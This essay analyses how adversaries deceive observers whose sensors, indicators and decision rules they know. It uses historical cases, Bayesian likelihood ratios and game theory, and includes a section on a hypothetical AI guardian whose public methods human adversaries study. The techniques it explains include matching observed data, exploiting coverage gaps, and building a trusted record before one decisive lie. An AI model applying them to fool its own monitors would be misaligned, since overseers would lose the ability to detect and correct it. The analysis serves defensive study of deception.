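# Deceiving an observer whose sensors are known

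## What an adversary can know about the observer watching it

Governments watch one another for signs of attack or forbidden weapons, and those being watched study their observers. In December 1995 American analysts saw what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the desert of north-western India. The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed the Indian prime minister's principal secretary a satellite photograph of the site and warned that a test would "backfire". No test followed, though Burr (2013), who edited the declassified American papers on it, thinks the prime minister had never authorised one. India did test at the same site in May 1998, and Washington had no warning.

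Military and intelligence writers study such cases under the name "denial and deception." How far an adversary can defeat observation by knowing how it is watched depends a good deal on exactly what it knows, and people often confuse the different things it might know.

### Terms

An observer watches an adversary in order to warn, deter or intervene. It may be an intelligence service, an arms inspectorate or a machine. A channel is one route by which information reaches the observer, such as satellite images, radio intercepts, agents or seismic stations. Few channels carry information directly from the event to the decision-maker. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-13.4*, the American manual on military deception, distinguishes "simple" conduits, which deliver data unchanged, from "complex" ones, which pass it through filters that may change the content, add context or delay delivery. *Multidisciplinary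 Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a collection of essays that the CIA's research office funded, describes the usual filters inside an intelligence service. Monitors collect information, analysts evaluate it, and gatekeepers decide what reaches the generals and ministers.

An indicator is a sign that the observer treats as evidence of a hidden activity, such as cables laid to a test shaft. It depends partly on the observer, who has to decide that the cables mean something. In Daniel and Herbig's example, a general who usually leads landings is away on other business, radio traffic is thin, and ships in port are unloading cargo when a fleet about to attack would be loading it. Each fact is unremarkable alone, but together they suggest that no amphibious attack is coming soon. An enemy who knows that analysts reason this way can arrange all three.

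Denial keeps true information from the observer through secrecy, concealment or timing. Deception gives the observer false information so that it acts to the deceiver's advantage. Writers disagree about how separate the two are. Daniel and colleagues put secrecy at the core of every deception, arguing that a deceiver always has some truth to protect. NATO's doctrine on the subject, *AJP-3.10.2* (2023), treats them as separate processes that support each other, and warns staffs against merging them in ways that would erode the legal and policy limits on deception. The distinction is also useful because denial and deception require different knowledge of the observer.

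Feedback is what the deceiver learns about whether the observer believes the false picture. According to Daniel and Herbig, a planted clue may arrive as intended, arrive garbled, arrive intact but be misread, be dismissed, or never arrive. The deceiver needs feedback to tell which of these has happened and to decide whether to send more clues, send fewer, or change them. But an observer who realises that the deceiver is studying its reactions can fake them, and so deceive the deceiver.

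### Four things to know about an observer

"They know how we watch them" can mean at least four things.

1. The adversary may know where and when the sensors look. Analysts told The Independent that India appeared to have timed its 1998 preparations to fall in gaps in American satellite coverage.
2. It may know which indicators count. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, argues that the American protest of 1995 showed India which signs the imagery analysts used.
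3. It may know what the observer already believes. In 1991 Iraq's high command expected the American-led coalition to attack through Kuwait, from the east and partly from the sea, and the coalition staged preparations for just that while its main force moved west.
4. It may know how the observer will respond. In 1973 Egypt mobilised and stood down so many times that Israel mostly stopped reacting, and then Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal.

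An adversary may know when an observer is watching without knowing which indicators the observer looks for. If it has only the satellite timetable, it has to cover or halt everything during each pass, because it cannot tell which detail would give it away. An adversary that knows the indicators can leave most of its activity in plain sight and take care only with the few things that matter, which takes less effort and looks more natural. Either kind of knowledge may be enough for denial.

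Deception usually requires more knowledge. The deceiver has to choose a false picture that the observer will accept, so it helps to know what the observer already believes. NATO doctrine advises planners that a belief is easier to reinforce than to change. The deceiver also has to know what the observer will do after accepting the picture. The same doctrine lists the intelligence a deception planner should ask for, and the list clearly covers three of the four kinds of knowledge. It includes the strengths and weaknesses of the enemy's surveillance, its capacity to process what it collects, profiles of its leaders and their biases, how they make decisions, and its record of falling for deception in recent wars. The doctrine covers the fourth kind, the indicators, elsewhere, where it requires planners to work out which signs the enemy must detect to reach the desired conclusion.

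In the 1973 case, the Egyptians learned how Israel would respond to their movements and also helped to shape that response. At first Israel mobilised its own forces when the Egyptians moved, and its commanders stopped doing so only after the movements had been repeated. Egypt also used diplomatic channels to reinforce an existing belief that Arab forces lacked unity and competent command. But knowing how an observer responds to one kind of signal is a poor guide to how it will respond to another. On NATO's account, Egypt judged correctly how Israel would react to one more exercise but failed to think through how it would react to a war that began on Yom Kippur, when most reservists were at home and easy to reach, and the roads were clear. Israel mobilised fast and counter-attacked.

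Historical cases differ in which of the four kinds of knowledge the adversary had. India in 1998 knew a good deal about the sensors and the indicators. The Allied deceivers of 1944 had unusual insight into what German commanders believed. It would be a mistake to apply a lesson from one case to the other without checking that both deceivers knew the same thing.

### Raising doubt and removing it

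Daniel and Herbig distinguish two kinds of deception. Later writers have kept the distinction, and Ryan and Singer use it almost unchanged in *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), a study of the war in Ukraine.

The less elegant kind of deception, which Daniel and Herbig call "A-type", raises ambiguity. Intelligence analysts assume that an enemy's preparations will make its purpose clearer as it gets closer to acting. The deceiver tries to prevent this by adding false possibilities as fast as the true one becomes clear. The lies need not convince anyone, but they must be plausible and concern something too important for the observer to ignore. The observer then either waits for more information, which gives the deceiver time, or spreads its forces to cover every possibility and is weak at each. Before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, the British threatened several other places in the Mediterranean,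 then pretended to postpone these invented invasions twice. German testimony after the war suggests confusion about both the place and the date.

The other kind, "M-type" or misleading deception, reduces ambiguity by making one wrong answer attractive, so that the observer commits its resources to that answer and leaves the other possibilities uncovered. Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 is the standard example. The historian Barton Whaley, whom Daniel and Herbig quote, wrote that the German stratagem left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong." The Germans could not hide the build-up on the border, so they explained it as an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain and exploited Stalin's expectation that Germany would issue an ultimatum before any attack.

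Misleading deception can gain the deceiver more than confusion can, but it seldom fully succeeds because prudent commanders keep something in reserve for other possibilities. When the target resists the false answer or delays choosing, the plan tends to produce only confusion, which may still be enough. Daniel and Herbig therefore treat the results as a range from utter confusion to confident error, whatever the deceiver originally intended.

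To increase ambiguity, a deceiver mainly needs to know what the observer would not risk ignoring. To mislead, it needs to know more about how the observer sees the situation, including which explanation the observer would find most natural for facts that can't be hidden.

### Why deceivers aim at decisions

Military writers expect a deception to change what the target does, while in everyday speech it is complete once the victim believes the lie. Daniel and colleagues list three goals in order, which are to condition the target's beliefs, to influence its actions, and to benefit from those actions. They complain that people call a deception successful when it has achieved only the first. American doctrine applies the same idea in a planning routine called "see, think, do", in which planners ask whether the target sees the event, whether it draws the intended conclusion, and what it then does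 or doesn't do.

A deception can create a false belief that never leads to action. NATO warns that a deception may plant the right impression in the enemy's intelligence service while the enemy commander remains unwilling or unable to act on it. Deceiving a military command may be equally fruitless if the command cannot influence its own government. A deception can also succeed without creating a false belief. An ambiguity-raising deception does this when the observer knows it is unsure and waits for one more confirmation.

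Ryan and Singer, summarising the American principles, note that the enemy's surveillance system is normally the route by which false information reaches the decision-maker, rather than the target. A planner who wants the enemy to overhear false radio traffic therefore has to make sure that nobody on his own side jams or bombs the enemy's listening posts, and NATO tells planners to coordinate on this. An adversary may thus prefer that all of the observer's sensors work perfectly.

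Accurate beliefs do not ensure that an observer makes safe decisions, because an adversary may know what evidence the observer requires before it acts. If an inspectorate acts only when two channels agree, an adversary who knows this rule can let the inspectors suspect the truth from one channel, provided the other detects nothing until the work is done. Better analysis of the first channel would not help, because the adversary is exploiting its knowledge of how the inspectorate responds.

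The observer can be a machine. NATO's definition of a decision-maker covers "a person or artificial intelligence", and Ryan and Singer describe deception as aimed at the human mind, the machines that people rely on, or both. A machine's "belief" can mean the estimate it acts on.

### A guardian whose methods are public

The same problem would arise for a guardian, a hypothetical AI system that people entrust with detecting and preventing catastrophic acts by other people, such as the release of an engineered pathogen. Like any other observer, it would have channels and indicators, and it would have some rule for when to step in. Its adversaries, the people who wanted to carry out such acts, would have strong reason to study it.

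An adversary might need little study to learn how the guardian watches it, because the guardian may have to use public methods. A public method is a way of observing whose sensors, indicators or decision rules are published or easily inferred. The guardian may have to publish its methods partly because it needs legitimacy. In a state under the rule of law, a system that searches people's affairs or stops them from acting needs legal authority, and the law granting that authority has to specify in some detail what the system may look at and what may trigger it. Consent also requires disclosure, since people cannot meaningfully agree to a form of watching that nobody will describe to them. Courts, legislatures and outside auditors cannot hold the guardian accountable and correct its mistakes without knowing how it reached its decisions, and a person it wrongly accused will want to know as well.

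A guardian that tried to keep its methods secret might fail, because methods leak. In 1995 the State Department wanted no public statement about Pokhran, but the *New York Times* published the story on 15 December, within days of the first diplomatic instructions. An observer also reveals itself by acting. Wisner could hardly have pressed India about the test site without revealing that the United States was watching it, and the photograph revealed much more. A guardian would have the same problem each time it intervened, because the people it stopped, and anyone who heard about it, would learn that something those people did was visible and counted as evidence. A patient adversary could learn more by staging harmless activities that resemble dangerous ones and noting which drew a reaction.

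These routes to publicity expose different things. A statute is likely to reveal the rules of response and perhaps the indicators, but not necessarily where a sensor is pointing at a given time. Repeated interventions reveal both indicators and responses. A leak can reveal anything. Calling a guardian "public" therefore does not specify how much an adversary knows, since the guardian could be open in one respect and obscure in another.

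There are three main views of how an adversary's knowledge of an observer affects that observer. The first is that an adversary who knows the observer's methods will usually deceive it. The second is that enough independent sensors defeat deception, even when the adversary knows about them. The third is that a published method can be safe if its designers built it to withstand adversaries who had read it.

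## The view that a known observer will be deceived

The historical evidence that a known observer will be deceived comes largely from Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969). Whaley listed every strategic surprise or deception he could find that opened a war, campaign or major battle between 1914 and 1968, a total of 68 cases from sixteen wars. One side used deception in 57 of these cases and achieved surprise in 50 of them, or 88 per cent. Two of the seven exceptions concern Germany's plan to invade Britain in 1940 and the hoax that followed it. Surprise was impossible because no invasion took place, but Whaley thought the deception had worked. Counting those two cases as successes gives 91 per cent, the figure that supporters of this view quote.

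### What Whaley counted

Whaley defined deception and surprise so that neither would automatically imply the other. He coded deception as any act intended to mislead, whether or not it worked, and surprise as the other side's failure to predict a sudden military action. In eleven of the 68 cases, the victim misread the situation although its opponent had not tried to mislead it, so Whaley counted it as surprised but not deceived.

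He then compared losses, leaving out the most extreme tenth of the battles. Attackers who had both deceived and surprised their enemy inflicted an average of 6.3 casualties for each one they suffered. The ratio was 2.0 for surprise without deception, 1.3 for deception that failed to surprise (only five battles), and 1.1 for battles with neither.

More important for the question of observation, some fairly specific warning reached the victim in every case Whaley studied. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer (1981), a former CIA officer who applied experimental psychology to intelligence work, noted that in ten of these cases a detailed plan of attack had reached the enemy beforehand. The enemy misjudged nine of the ten plans, believing all five fakes and dismissing four of the five genuine ones as fakes.

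Ten cases are very few, and the larger counts probably overstate how well deception works, though it is hard to tell by how much. If an observer sees through a ruse and the attacker calls off the attack, no battle takes place and Whaley's list has no entry for it. A ruse that failed because the enemy never noticed it leaves little trace outside the deceiver's own files, and Whaley finished his research shortly before the British and American governments began to open their files on the Second World War. Some successes must be missing too, because a victim who never learns of a deception will blame the defeat on bad luck or bad judgement, and nobody knows whether more failures or more successes are missing.

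Whaley also searched harder for deception in some battles than in others. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, he recalls that only six cases came to him already labelled as deception. About halfway through the work, he made it a rule of thumb to look for even faint hints of deception wherever a source reported surprise, and then to seek confirmation from independent sources. The rule is useful for finding deceptions, and those he found with it are probably real, but it is a poor basis for counting them because he was less likely to look closely at a battle with a ruse but no surprise. He names lopsided casualties as another possible sign of deception. If he followed that clue while compiling the list, the casualty ratios are partly circular.

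The comparison group is also weak. Whaley included 53 operations that involved neither surprise nor deception, a category he himself calls "grossly under-represented." *Military Deception in Focus*, an article in the Journal of Information Warfare, avoids this problem by drawing 40 historical battles at random. It reports deception in 30 to 53 per cent of them, whereas earlier estimates had exceeded 80 per cent. This corrects the impression that nearly all commanders deceive, but it does not show how often they succeed when they try.

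Even a perfect count of this kind would not show whether deceivers gain their advantage from knowing the observer. Whaley's criteria for including a case do not cover how much the deceiver knew about the enemy's sensors or indicators, and 40 of the 68 cases date from the 1940s, when no observer had satellites. He suspected that better surveillance was changing the pattern. Surprise by secrecy alone seemed to him to be becoming rarer, because intelligence analysis was improving faster than concealment, while surprise aided by deception was becoming more common. He could not check this because he had no count of all the battles fought in each decade.

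### How an observer loses evidence it already has

Heuer argues that warnings fail because people tend to perceive what they expect and fit new information into the picture they already have. This explains NATO's advice to reinforce an enemy's beliefs instead of trying to change them. Heuer writes that deceptions that follow this principle "seldom fail." By his summary of Whaley's cases, 79 per cent exploited something the victim already believed. The CIA's *Deception Maxims* (1981), a set of working rules for deception planners, lists the same advice first and calls it Magruder's principle.

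The routine of intelligence work makes matters worse. Analysts usually meet a problem early, when evidence is thin, and must report on it within days. Later reports arrive one at a time, each too weak to overturn the first judgement, so analysts explain them away and nobody reassesses the evidence as a whole. Heuer cites an American review of the failure to foresee the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, in which analysts described hastily comparing each day's reports with the previous day's. A deceiver facing such an organisation can tolerate many leaks. In the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit one of the German agents it controlled, hoping to make its other controlled agents look better by comparison, but the Germans went on trusting him whatever he did.

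Exposing the lie may not undo its effect either. In one experiment that Heuer describes, psychologists asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers. Even after the psychologists explained that the scores were fictitious, the subjects tended to believe that they were as good or bad at the task as their scores had indicated. An analyst who learns that a source is working for the enemy may similarly keep the beliefs that the source created, perhaps by reasoning that a particular report was true anyway.

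Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, and Heuer concedes that it is difficult to show that one of these biases was the main cause of any given historical blunder. His principle also protects observers in some situations, because the stubbornness that helps a deceiver who reinforces the target's beliefs hinders one who has to change them. Heuer gives the example of a watch office, whose staff look for signs of attack every day and tend to overestimate the chance of one. He thinks it would be extremely difficult to persuade them that nothing is happening. His psychology therefore predicts failure where the adversary can find a false picture that the observer already half believes, not for every known observer.

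A deceiver may still get past the watch office by provoking false alerts until nobody heeds them, as Egypt did with Israel in 1973. Whaley's figures loosely fit this. False alerts preceded 17 of the 102 surprises he examined, but only 3 of 61 operations that surprised nobody. In at least five of the 17, some of the early warnings were correct when sent, but the attacker then postponed. Several excellent spies lost their reputations this way just before they warned of the actual attack.

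Michael Handel, a political scientist who studied surprise attack, argued that becoming more suspicious can leave an observer worse off, because an analyst on guard against deception starts to doubt accurate reports as well as false ones. Heuer explains that a suspicious analyst is likely to discard reports that conflict with existing beliefs, because those reports look out of place. If the deceiver has been encouraging those beliefs, the analyst will be discarding accurate reports.

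An observer who suspects deception can also see it where none exists. In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely cover for an Egyptian attack. Sadat came, and the two countries later made peace. The theory that an enemy is lying is hard to disprove once somebody has adopted it, because almost any fact can be made to fit it. Heuer suspects that such mistakes are common and seem rare only because historians seldom write about them.

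He still recommended that analysts write down every plausible explanation and ask how well each piece of evidence separates one explanation from another. He also wanted them to consider what they were not seeing. If the enemy were planning an attack, what traces would that leave, how likely would the observer be to notice them, and what follows if they are absent? These are the right questions, and they can be stated exactly in probability theory. Doing so shows that there is a limit that even an observer free of every human bias, such as a well-built machine, cannot overcome by reasoning.

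### When the data look the same either way

Let the hidden activity be preparations for a weapons test. Before looking, the observer gives the preparations some probability, called the prior. The odds are that probability divided by the probability that there are no preparations, so a prior of 5 per cent means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Bayes' rule gives the odds after looking:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

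The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if preparations are under way, divided by its probability if they are not. A ratio of 8 makes the observer considerably more suspicious, a ratio of one-fifth reassures it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If an adversary can make every possible observation equally probable in both cases, the ratio is always 1. Better analysis cannot help the observer then, because the data contain no information about whether preparations are under way.

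Suppose undisguised preparations show visible signs 80 per cent of the time. When there are no preparations, something innocent produces the same signs 10 per cent of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. If the observer looks and sees no such signs, the probability of that result is 20 per cent if preparations are under way and 90 per cent if they are not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. The odds of preparations fall from 1:19 to about 1:86, which lowers the estimate from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

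Now suppose that the adversary knows what the observer looks for and can hide its preparations so well that the observer sees nothing 90 per cent of the time. Seeing nothing is then just as likely with preparations as without them, so the estimate should stay at 5 per cent. An observer that keeps using the old figures will still report 1.2 per cent, which makes the danger look about four times smaller than it is.

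The error grows with repetition. If each look is independent of the last, three quiet looks lower the unwary observer's estimate to about 0.06 per cent, while the correct figure is still 5 per cent. Buying more passes of the same satellite would increase this observer's confidence without providing any new information.

An adversary can also bring the ratio to 1 by filling the quiet periods with harmless activity that looks like preparation, so that signs appear 80 per cent of the time whether or not it is preparing. Seeing signs would normally raise the observer's estimate from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent, but against this adversary the estimate should stay at 5 per cent. If the observer thinks there is an even chance that the adversary would hide preparations well enough to bring the ratio to 1, its estimates should fall between those for an adversary that would and one that would not.

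| What the adversary does | Estimate after seeing nothing | Estimate after seeing signs |
|---|---|---|
| Disguises nothing | 1.2% | 30% |
| Has an even chance of hiding well | 3.1% | 19% |
| Certainly hides well | 5% | 5% |
| Stages harmless look-alikes when idle | 5% | 5% |

Most adversaries' imitation will be imperfect, so it helps to measure how close they have come. The usual measure is the total variation distance. Let P be the probability distribution of observations if preparations are under way, and Q the distribution if they are not. The observer chooses a set of observations that will trigger an alarm. The total variation distance is the largest difference, over all possible choices of this set, between the probability of an alarm under P and under Q. It equals half the sum, over all possible observations, of the absolute difference between their probabilities under P and Q. It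 is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when no observation can occur under both.

This distance fixes the best performance open to the observer. Suppose preparations and no preparations are equally likely beforehand. The observer errs by staying silent when there are preparations or by sounding the alarm when there are none, and its overall error rate is half the sum of those two chances. That works out as half of 1 minus the gap just described. Since no alarm rule can have a gap larger than the total variation distance, the error rate is at least

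(1 − total variation distance) ÷ 2

In the example, undisguised preparations give a distance of 0.7 and a minimum error rate of 15 per cent. Perfect hiding gives a distance of 0 and a minimum error rate of 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin.

Knowing the observer helps the adversary, who has to match only the data that the observer collects to bring the ratio to 1. An adversary who knows that the only sensor is a camera can ignore heat, noise and gossip. A sensor that the adversary does not know about, or cannot fool, may keep P and Q apart, so much depends on how many channels the observer has.

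The mathematics does not show that an adversary can match the data. Imitation takes money and time, and Zhang and Zhu (2018) tried to account for this in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*. In their game, a sender knows a hidden quantity and reports it to a receiver, who must then act. The sender wants the receiver to act as if the quantity were larger than it is, but incurs a larger penalty the further the report is from the truth. Zhang and Zhu find equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone, that divide the possible values into two regions. In the "deceivable" region, the sender sends the same message for every value, so the receiver learns only that the value lies in that region. This is the case of a likelihood ratio of 1. In the "undeceivable" region, each value leads to a different report. The reports may all be exaggerated,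 but the receiver knows the sender's strategy and can work back to the truth.

Their receiver can also investigate, and obtains noisy evidence about which part of the deceivable region contains the true value. So a known observer also faces a known deceiver, and can learn as much from systematic lies as from honest reports. The model does make this much easier for the receiver, because both players know nearly everything about the game except the hidden value. They know how much the sender gains by misleading and what lying costs, whereas a real observer has to guess at both.

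### Why a good record proves little

An observer that doubts its channels might rely on whichever has been right most often. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Axelrod (1979) explains why a deceiver would want it to do so. He considered resources that can produce a surprise, such as double agents, broken codes, new weapons, or a routine that one side suddenly abandons. Using such a resource usually risks revealing it, so its owner must decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important. Axelrod modeled how a rational actor would choose.

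In a simplified version of the problem, a deceiver controls an agent whom the enemy trusts. Chances to lie come up one at a time. Ninety-nine in a hundred are worth 1 unit to the deceiver, and one in a hundred is worth 100. A single lie exposes the agent, and between occasions there is also a 5 per cent chance of losing him for another reason. Call the agent's value at the start of an occasion V. If the deceiver lies only on the big occasions, V equals 0.01 × 100 plus 0.99 × 0.95 × V, which makes V about 17. Saving the agent for the next occasion is then worth about 16 units. The deceiver should therefore have the agent tell the truth on every small occasion and lie the first time the stakes reach 100.

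The agent's spotless record gives the enemy almost no evidence about that day. The record covers small matters, on which the deceiver had no reason to lie. An honest agent and a controlled one send the same reports on such matters, so the likelihood ratio of the record is 1.

This reasoning holds only up to a limit, because with these numbers the deceiver would lie on any occasion worth more than about 16 units. If the agent once told the truth when a lie would have gained the other side 50, that report *is* evidence of honesty, because a controlled agent would have lied. A record therefore supports trust up to roughly the highest stakes at which the channel has already proved accurate. But there may be no earlier occasion with stakes as high as those of the catastrophes an observer most wants to prevent.

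Axelrod drew two conclusions for policy. Leaders may become overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes grow large, and the potential for surprise and deception may increase as observation technology improves. A plausible explanation for the second is that observers trust better sensors more, and the more an observer trusts a sensor, the more an adversary gains from one well-timed deception through it.

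### Whether AI favours the deceiver

The most recent version of the argument concerns nuclear weapons. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist argues that AI will help those who hide more than those who seek. He disagrees with some strategists who fear that AI, combined with cheap and plentiful sensors, will soon find the mobile missile launchers and submarines that countries rely on to survive a first strike.

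*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a favourable review of the book, gives Geist's two reasons. One is that the incoming data may be wrong, through accident or enemy design. An observer therefore needs a theory of which data to discount, and it cannot get that theory from the same doubtful data. This is the likelihood problem again, because the ratio depends on what the adversary can fake, and the observer has to assume something about that beforehand.

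Geist's other reason comes from computer science, and it would apply even if every sensor reading were accurate. Many arrangements of enemy forces would fit any set of sensor readings. More readings rule out some arrangements, but they also add to the work of finding one that fits them all, and in the hardest cases that work grows faster than anyone can add computing power. An attacker can't use an answer that arrives after the launchers have moved.

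Geist also expects the hunted side to use countermeasures. It knows its own missiles and submarines better than the attacker does, and can test decoys and other countermeasures in its own simulations before it needs them. He thinks AI will be most useful for this work. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review that shares the book's title, describes the systems he calls "fog-of-war machines." They would combine forged images, false radar and radio signals, and physical objects built to confuse an AI classifier. In such a world, Geist writes, states "will have no choice but to seek security by impairing their adversaries' situational awareness."

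Both reviewers admire the book but identify different gaps. Insight Turkey criticizes Geist for saying little about non-Western thinking or regional rivalries, such as those in South Asia and the Middle East, and for making no specific proposals for arms control or crisis management. These criticisms of the book's coverage are fair, but they don't undermine its main argument.

Lin's reservations bear more directly on the main argument. He points out that the results about computing time apply to the worst possible battlefield. On an average one, a system might do well enough to be very valuable to a commander. The system may also not need the best answer. Methods that find a nearly correct solution often need far less computing, and some guarantee a limit on the error, provided that the designers' assumptions about the problem hold.

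However, an enemy who knows how the system searches has every reason to make the battlefield harder than average, and can look for the simplifying assumption behind an approximate method and violate it. Lin himself says the question is whether a designer can safely promise that the commander will never meet the worst case. The hider's advantage also depends on accurate information about the attacker's sensors and software. A hider who simulates the attacker's search using wrong information may perfect a decoy against a system that the attacker does not use.

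## The view that enough independent sensors defeat deception

R. V. Jones, the physicist who built up Britain's scientific intelligence during the Second World War, described deception as a contest over channels in *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a talk he gave at the CIA in 1993. He compared an intelligence service to a human head, which depends on sight, sound, smell and touch. The observer opens as many channels as possible, hoping the opponent will fail to block some of them. The opponent sends false signals, preferably consistent ones, through as many channels as it can. Jones advised the observer to add channels and to make each one more discriminating, so that a false signal is less likely to pass for a genuine one.

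Suppose a country parks a wooden missile launcher among trees to draw attention away from a real one. It may look right in a daytime photograph, but a thermal camera will show no warm engine at night, wood returns a different radar echo from steel, and nobody will overhear a crew on the radio. The country can fix each fault separately, with a heater, metal sheeting and a man with a transmitter, but keeping the fixes consistent is harder. If the man reports that the launcher has moved, the heater has to move too, and there have to be wheel tracks between the two places.

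### Why consistency is expensive

The traces of a real activity agree with one another without extra effort, because they all have the same cause. Digging a shaft for a weapons test disturbs the ground, and the machinery gives off heat. Lorries come and go, somebody buys cement and cable, and the site needs radio or telephone links. Engineers are away from their usual jobs for weeks. These events also happen in a natural order, so the cement arrives before the shaft is lined.

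A forger who wants to stage such a project has to produce each trace separately and make them all agree in time and place. Ten kinds of trace give an analyst 45 pairs to compare. Most comparisons would reveal nothing, but the forger doesn't know which ones the analyst will make. More convincing staging is also more expensive, because it requires doing more of the real work, such as digging a shaft.

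An adversary hiding a real project must suppress or explain away every trace, and one that escapes may be enough to raise suspicion. More channels therefore help the observer against both denial and deception, but to detect a staged activity the observer has to notice which traces are missing, which people find harder than noticing those that are present.

This argument applies only to a deceiver who wants the observer to believe one false picture. A deceiver who only wants to raise doubt can send contradictory signals through every channel. Even a deceiver who wants to convey one false picture can avoid most of the work of forging signals by lying about very little. A military exercise with real troops looks consistent on every sensor because it is real, and only its stated purpose is false.

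### Finding concealed missiles

The best-known modern case for the power of sensors concerns nuclear forces. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argue that deterrence has long depended on the impossibility of destroying a country's whole arsenal in a first strike, and that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their weapons. ("Counterforce" means attacking the enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities.) States have protected their arsenals by hardening them, as with concrete silos, and by concealing them, which includes keeping launchers on the move. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, an essay on nuclear command systems, similarly argues that accurate weapons have largely cancelled the benefit of hardening and that remote sensing is now eroding the benefit of concealment. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt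 for Mobile Missiles* (2020) also describes a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces.

More recent writers put more weight on combining sensors. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* describes pairing radar satellites, which can see through cloud and darkness, with optical ones, which can then identify a ship's class and what it carries on deck. Weather, night and camouflage each used to offer some concealment, but a hider facing both kinds of satellite has to defeat them at the same time, which is much more complicated. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how AI might extend this. Drones could watch mobile launchers continuously while algorithms merged data from many sources fast enough to track the launchers in nearly real time. Sensors laid in advance in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland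 and Britain, could warn of passing submarines.

Horowitz himself doubts that this would make a disarming strike practical. The attacker would have to track launchers across a large country simultaneously and pass their positions to its weapons. The weapons would take time to arrive, and the launchers would move in the meantime. At sea, underwater drones are small, have little power and communicate poorly, and covering even the known chokepoints would require an enormous number of sensors. The other side would also be trying to hide throughout, unless the attack came without warning.

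These objections are strong against the nuclear argument but weaker against the general view about sensors. An attacker who wants to disarm a country has to find every weapon. If it has a 95 per cent chance of locating each of fifty launchers, independently, its chance of locating all fifty is about 8 per cent. An observer who wants only a warning may need to see just one launcher leave its garrison at an odd time, and it doesn't have to hit anything. For such an observer, the trends that Lieber and Press describe matter more than Horowitz's doubts. But their case is mainly about finding hidden forces, and a network that found every launcher-shaped object in a country might still count wooden decoys as real launchers.

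### Looking for signs of deception

Extra channels help only if somebody compares them, and several writers have tried to turn that comparison into a method. Whaley, whose catalogue of surprise attacks supplied much of the evidence for the opposite view, worked on one with Jeffrey Busby. Their "congruity theory" starts from the idea that a fake must differ from the real thing somewhere, so an observer who knows the real thing well enough can find the mismatch. They compared forty-six kinds of detective and found that all but one used the same general procedures, though the most successful seemed to rely a good deal on intuition. They concluded that an observer can always detect deception in theory and often does in practice. Detection can still fail in practice because the mismatch may lie in something the observer doesn't measure, in which case its data look the same for the fake as for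 the real thing.

Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, put congruity theory first in a longer procedure because analysts often miss anomalies or blame them on a faulty sensor. The next step uses Jones's ideas on how to unmask a "spoof." When something looks odd, the analyst examines it through several channels, at both higher and lower resolution, and checks how the data vary. A forger may match the average level of radio traffic but forget that real traffic has busy and quiet days. Finally, Jones recommended experiments, which force the opponent to react and so produce more evidence. Experiments help because improvising a consistent response to something unexpected is much harder than preparing a consistent picture in advance.

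The third step is Heuer's advice to weigh every plausible explanation, which he later made into an eight-step procedure, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. It also records how the analyst reached a judgement. Stech and Elsässer think the procedure can make an analyst easier to deceive, because it encourages him to ask how likely a hypothesis is, given the evidence, without asking how often the same evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false. A deceiver can exploit this by faking a sign that often accompanies an activity but also has other causes.

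Stech and Elsässer give the example of an analyst who detects krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and infers a uranium enrichment programme. (Krypton is a sign of reprocessing spent nuclear fuel, not of enrichment, but the logic is unaffected.) Engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so the gas is much weaker evidence in a country with many pipelines. The country might even release it on purpose, as a cheap way to frighten its neighbours. Stech and Elsässer therefore have the analyst estimate how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true and if it were false, and they include deception among the hypotheses.

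They also separate "local" deception, which affects one observation, from "global" deception, which an adversary coordinates. A single blank photograph might mean fog or a smokescreen, and a single false report might come from an agent who wants more money or from a double agent. Fog and greed are unlikely to produce the same pattern across many sensors over several weeks, but a coordinated deception should. A forger has to keep the false reports consistent to avoid exposure, but reports that agree too neatly may also reveal the deception.

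Stech and Elsässer tried the method on the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Japan planned to seize Midway and destroy the American aircraft carriers when they came to retake it. American codebreakers had reconstructed about 90 per cent of the plan, so the carriers were already waiting near Midway, while false radio traffic made them appear to be in the South Pacific. Japanese forces had seen carriers there on 17 May but not afterwards, and the carriers had no obvious reason to stay. American patrols from Midway had also extended their range from 500 to 700 miles. Stech and Elsässer gave an ambush a starting probability of 9 per cent, then added the evidence Japan had at the time. The estimate rose to 70 per cent in May and 98 per cent by 3 June. They suggest that a Japanese feint towards Australia or New Guinea might have shown whether the carriers were in the South Pacific, because carriers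 simulated by radio could not have come out to meet it.

The 98 per cent figure deserves little trust, because Stech and Elsässer chose the probabilities themselves, sixty years after the battle and knowing how it ended. When they only counted the evidence, ten items favoured an ambush and seven opposed it, while nine favoured and nine opposed the outcome Japan expected. The near certainty therefore comes mostly from the probabilities they chose. A fairer test would include many episodes without deception, to measure how often the method wrongly detects it.

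Their more modest finding is probably sound. The Japanese planners had thought of an ambush and had much of the relevant evidence, but they considered the possibilities one at a time and never compared all of them against all the evidence. Some of the best evidence was also negative, such as the absence of sightings after 17 May. McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, reports that counting negative evidence as well as positive improves this kind of analysis.

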